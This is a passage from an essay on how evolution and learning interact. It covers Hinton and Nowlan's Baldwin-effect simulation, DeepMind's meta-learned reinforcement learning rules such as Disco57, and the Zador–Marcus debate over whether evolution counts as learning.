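Evolution and learning can also work together. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn can influence what their descendants inherit, even though no learned information enters the genes. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated this with a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to set them is any use. A gene for each connection has the value 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). In the first generation, half the genes were question marks and the rest were equally often 1 and 0. Each of the 1,000 organisms then tried up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections, and stopped if it found the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

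1 + 19*n* / 1000

where *n* is the number of trials it had left.

Without learning, selection cannot favor organisms that are only partly correct, because one with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Even a perfect organism would usually fail to pass on its advantage, because a child that took half its genes from an unrelated partner would have about five wrong connections.

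With learning, an organism that has ten correct genes and ten question marks has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, and about a 62% chance over its life. If it succeeds after 400 trials, its score is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, compared with 1 for an organism that never succeeds. An organism with 15 correct genes and five question marks needs only 32 trials on average and scores about 19.4. Each additional correct gene now helps, so evolution can improve the organisms step by step. In the simulation, the wrong genes disappeared and correct ones spread after far fewer than a million organisms, while the same search without learning never succeeded.

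Inheritance did not completely replace learning, however, and roughly 45% of the genes remained question marks. Hinton and Nowlan explained that there is little pressure to fix the last few, because learning them takes only a few trials. This is right for two question marks, which take about four trials, but 45% of the genes is nine question marks. By the formula, an organism with nine question marks scores about 12 on average and one with eight scores about 15, a considerable advantage. Chance probably explains the other question marks. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong genes, and only those could succeed. Their descendants took over, and if all of these had a question mark in the same position, no correct gene was left there to spread.

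Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they accepted that the Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can already improve an ability in small steps. The organism must also be able to recognise success, and that ability has to evolve first. Their result still undermines a simple division between the innate and the learned, because a chick may now hatch with an expectation that its distant ancestors had to learn.

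### Machines that search for a learning rule

A genome can also specify how an animal learns. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applied the bottleneck to learning by evolving compact rules for changing connections. Engineers usually write learning rules by hand, including those for reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) reports that a DeepMind program discovered a reinforcement learning rule from toy tasks, and that the rule worked to some extent on Atari games.

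Oh et al. (2025, *Nature*) then did this on a much larger scale. A designer normally writes the loss, the formula that determines how an agent changes after each experience. The DeepMind team replaced this formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which uses an agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should update. Agents also output extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the meta-network could learn how to use them.

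The meta-network started with random weights, so its first learning rule was random too. A large population of agents then used it to learn, each in its own environment. The program measured how well they did and calculated how to change the meta-network so that they would have learned better. Each agent therefore learns from its own experience in an inner loop, while an outer loop improves the rule using the experience of all the agents.

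Disco57, the rule the researchers obtained from 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's level, and beat earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also trained agents well in two collections of environments it had not encountered. Adding these collections to the training produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Both rules also worked in other unseen games, such as NetHack. The extra predictions signaled events like an approaching large reward.

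This is a good example of Sutton's lesson, since search found a rule of the kind that experts used to write, and the rule improved with more computation and more varied environments. The researchers still supplied the environments, the rewards, the agents' networks and gradient descent, which both loops use. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares other methods, including evolution and asking a language model to propose new rules. Using a language model brings human knowledge back in.

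### Does evolution count as learning?

Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning with number of offspring as the reward. He suggests that neural network training could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because it has to replace both evolution and individual learning. On this view, comparing a network's training data with a child's experience is unfair, because the child also benefits from its ancestors' evolution.

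Marcus considers the claim that evolution is a form of learning one of the weakest replies to nativism. If evolution counts as learning, he argues, the word covers everything that Plato, Locke and Chomsky had in mind, and one could call rock formations a product of learning too. He sees evolution as a way to build machinery that contains prior knowledge, not as an alternative to having such knowledge.

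Marcus is right that evolution shouldn't count as learning when the question is what an animal has before experience, because otherwise nothing would be innate. But Sutton is concerned with what engineers write by hand, and evolution is a search that uses no human knowledge. A chick's innate expectation about objects is therefore compatible with his lesson. Sutton also advises leaving even space and objects for each agent to discover, because he considers them details of one particular world. The chick's expectation is harder to reconcile with that advice, since chicks have only ever lived in that world and most robots will too.

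Evolution also required a vast amount of trial and error. Zador estimates that it involved quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and Marcus warns that a machine that starts from nothing would have to repeat much of this. DeepMind avoided most of it by searching only for a learning rule and by using gradient descent, which can calculate which change would help, whereas evolution has to try changes out. Engineers can also copy what evolution has found. Convolution, for example, was partly inspired by the receptive fields of the visual cortex.
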